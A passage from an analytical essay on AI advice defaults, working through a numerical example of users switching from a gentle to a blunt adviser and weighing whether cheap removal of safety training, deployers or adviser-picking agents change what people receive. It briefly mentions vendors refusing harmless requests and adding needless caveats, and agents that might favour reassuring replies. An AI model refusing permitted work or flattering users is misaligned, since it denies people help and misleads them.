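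But it might not be much use to her. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers freely. So people can build a model with a very different background, but whether it counts as an alternative depends on how usable it has to be.

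### A worked example

Suppose a good blunt adviser exists and 1,000,000 people use an app with a gentle default. Of these, 30% would prefer the blunt adviser if they knew it well, 66% think about switching at some point, and 20% would judge the blunt adviser correctly without trying it. Suppose also that these three conditions are independent and that people switch only if they meet all three.

Then 300,000 people would prefer the blunt adviser. Of these, 198,000 think about it, and 39,600 of those realise that it would suit them better. These 39,600 switch, and the other 960,400, or 96%, stay.

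All three inputs are illustrative. Two are made up, and the 66% comes from the estimate that 34% of people never think about their choice of search engine, which may not hold for AI advice. But the example shows which changes would matter. The last column gives the result if the app had started with the blunt adviser and the same assumptions applied to people who prefer the gentle one.

| Change | Switch to blunt | Keep gentle | Would end up with gentle if blunt were the default |
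|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39,600 | 960,400 | 92,400 |
| Removing safety training costs $2 and not $200 | 39,600 | 960,400 | 92,400 |
| Everyone thinks about switching | 60,000 | 940,000 | 140,000 |
| Everyone judges the other adviser correctly | 198,000 | 802,000 | 462,000 |
| Everyone does both | 300,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |

Making safety training cheaper to remove doesn't directly change how many people keep the default, because the alternative already exists and users' choices don't depend on what it cost to build. At $200, removal costs half a cent for each person who switched. A lower cost would matter only indirectly, for example if it led people to build a greater variety of advisers and more users found one they preferred.

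Correct beliefs make the largest difference of any single change, raising the number of people who switch from 39,600 to 198,000. Even then, the default claim is narrowly true, because although 70% of people prefer gentle advice, only 46% would get it if the app had started with the blunt adviser. The claim is false only in the last row, where people end up with the adviser they prefer whichever one they start with.

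Assuming independence probably underestimates how many users switch, because people who would like blunt advice may be more likely to look for it. If 90% of them thought about switching and 60% of those judged the blunt adviser correctly, 162,000 would switch. But 84% of all users would still stay, and no change in attention or beliefs could raise the number who switch above 300,000.

### One builder can serve millions

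The objector can answer that it doesn't matter how few people have the skill to alter a model, because one person can do it and everyone else can use the result.

This is a good reply to a critic who says alternatives are available only to experts. It doesn't affect the worked example, which already assumes one builder serves everyone who wants the blunt adviser. With enough money for the infrastructure Peter mentions, the builder could have served all 1,000,000 people, but only 39,600 came.

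The reply is stronger if the builder is a deployer who already has users. Suppose half of the million people get their advice through a dating app, and the app's company switches to the blunt adviser. That moves 500,000 people at once. On the example's assumptions, about 46,000 of them would later go back to gentle advice if they could. About 454,000 would stay with the blunt adviser, more than ten times as many as would have found it themselves.

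If many deployers did this, most use might no longer follow the vendor's default, and the claim that most people keep the default would be false of vendors' defaults. Deployers have the means, since standing instructions may be enough, but there is hardly any public evidence on whether they do it. The users in this example moved because somebody changed the default for them. The woman would read blunter advice because the dating company chose it for her, much as HUMAIN chooses the norms for people who open its chatbot.

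### The threat of leaving

A small group of people who can leave can sometimes protect everyone else. If a shop overcharges and a few careful customers go elsewhere, the owner may lower the price for all. The objector can argue that vendors likewise stay close to what users want because they know people can build alternatives.

There seems to be no study of whether cheap removal has this effect on AI vendors, but the example shows when it might. With a gentle default, the vendor loses 39,600 people to the blunt adviser. If it switched to a blunt default, it would lose 92,400 to gentle competitors, because more people prefer gentle advice. The threat of users leaving would therefore encourage the vendor to keep the gentle norm.

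Unlike a lower price, a blunter adviser wouldn't benefit every user. The threat of losing users to altered models should put more pressure on vendors to drop norms that almost nobody wants, such as refusing harmless requests. A vendor that stops refusing them pleases the users who might leave and annoys few others. OpenAI announced that a new model used fewer unnecessary caveats. This is consistent with such pressure, but the company could have had other reasons, and competing vendors are probably a greater threat to it than altered models.

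A vendor can also keep its most demanding users by offering a setting. The people who would have left turn on the blunt style, and everyone else continues to get gentle advice. If the threat of losing users does persuade a vendor to change its default, most people will receive the new norm as they did the old one, without having chosen it. The objector would then be right that users have some influence over vendors, but most users would still keep whatever the vendor provides, as the critic claims.

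### Agents that switch for people

Finally, the objector replies that in the future an AI agent could try several advisers on the woman's behalf and send her questions to the one that suits her best, even if she didn't know that altered models exist.

An agent that made switching effortless would make a large difference only if it also corrected people's mistaken beliefs or acted on a better judgement than theirs. In the search experiment, almost everyone who had to choose and received help with the settings stayed with Google. In the worked example, an agent that only reminded everyone to choose would raise the number who switch from 39,600 to 60,000. If it also correctly predicted which option each person would prefer after trying both, the number would rise to 300,000.

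In that second case the default claim would be false, because 700,000 people would get gentle advice whichever adviser the app started with. Only this reply, of the three, could refute the default claim for users who choose for themselves. Easy removal of safety training would help, since the agent needs a variety of advisers to choose from, but the result would depend mostly on the agent's judgement.

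It is hard to say how good that judgement would be. An agent could easily find out which adviser the woman rates highest after one reply, but choosing on that basis would favour the reassuring manner that vendors already reward. To find out which adviser serves her better, the agent might have to follow her for months. It would also need a standard of good advice. If it used a vendor's model to score the replies, gentle ones might score higher for the same reason that the vendor's model writes them.

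The agent would also have defaults, and nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined already depended on three vendors' models. A vendor's agent might never consult a competitor's adviser unless its user thought to ask. Giving similar people agents with different initial settings would test whether those settings affect the advice they end up with.
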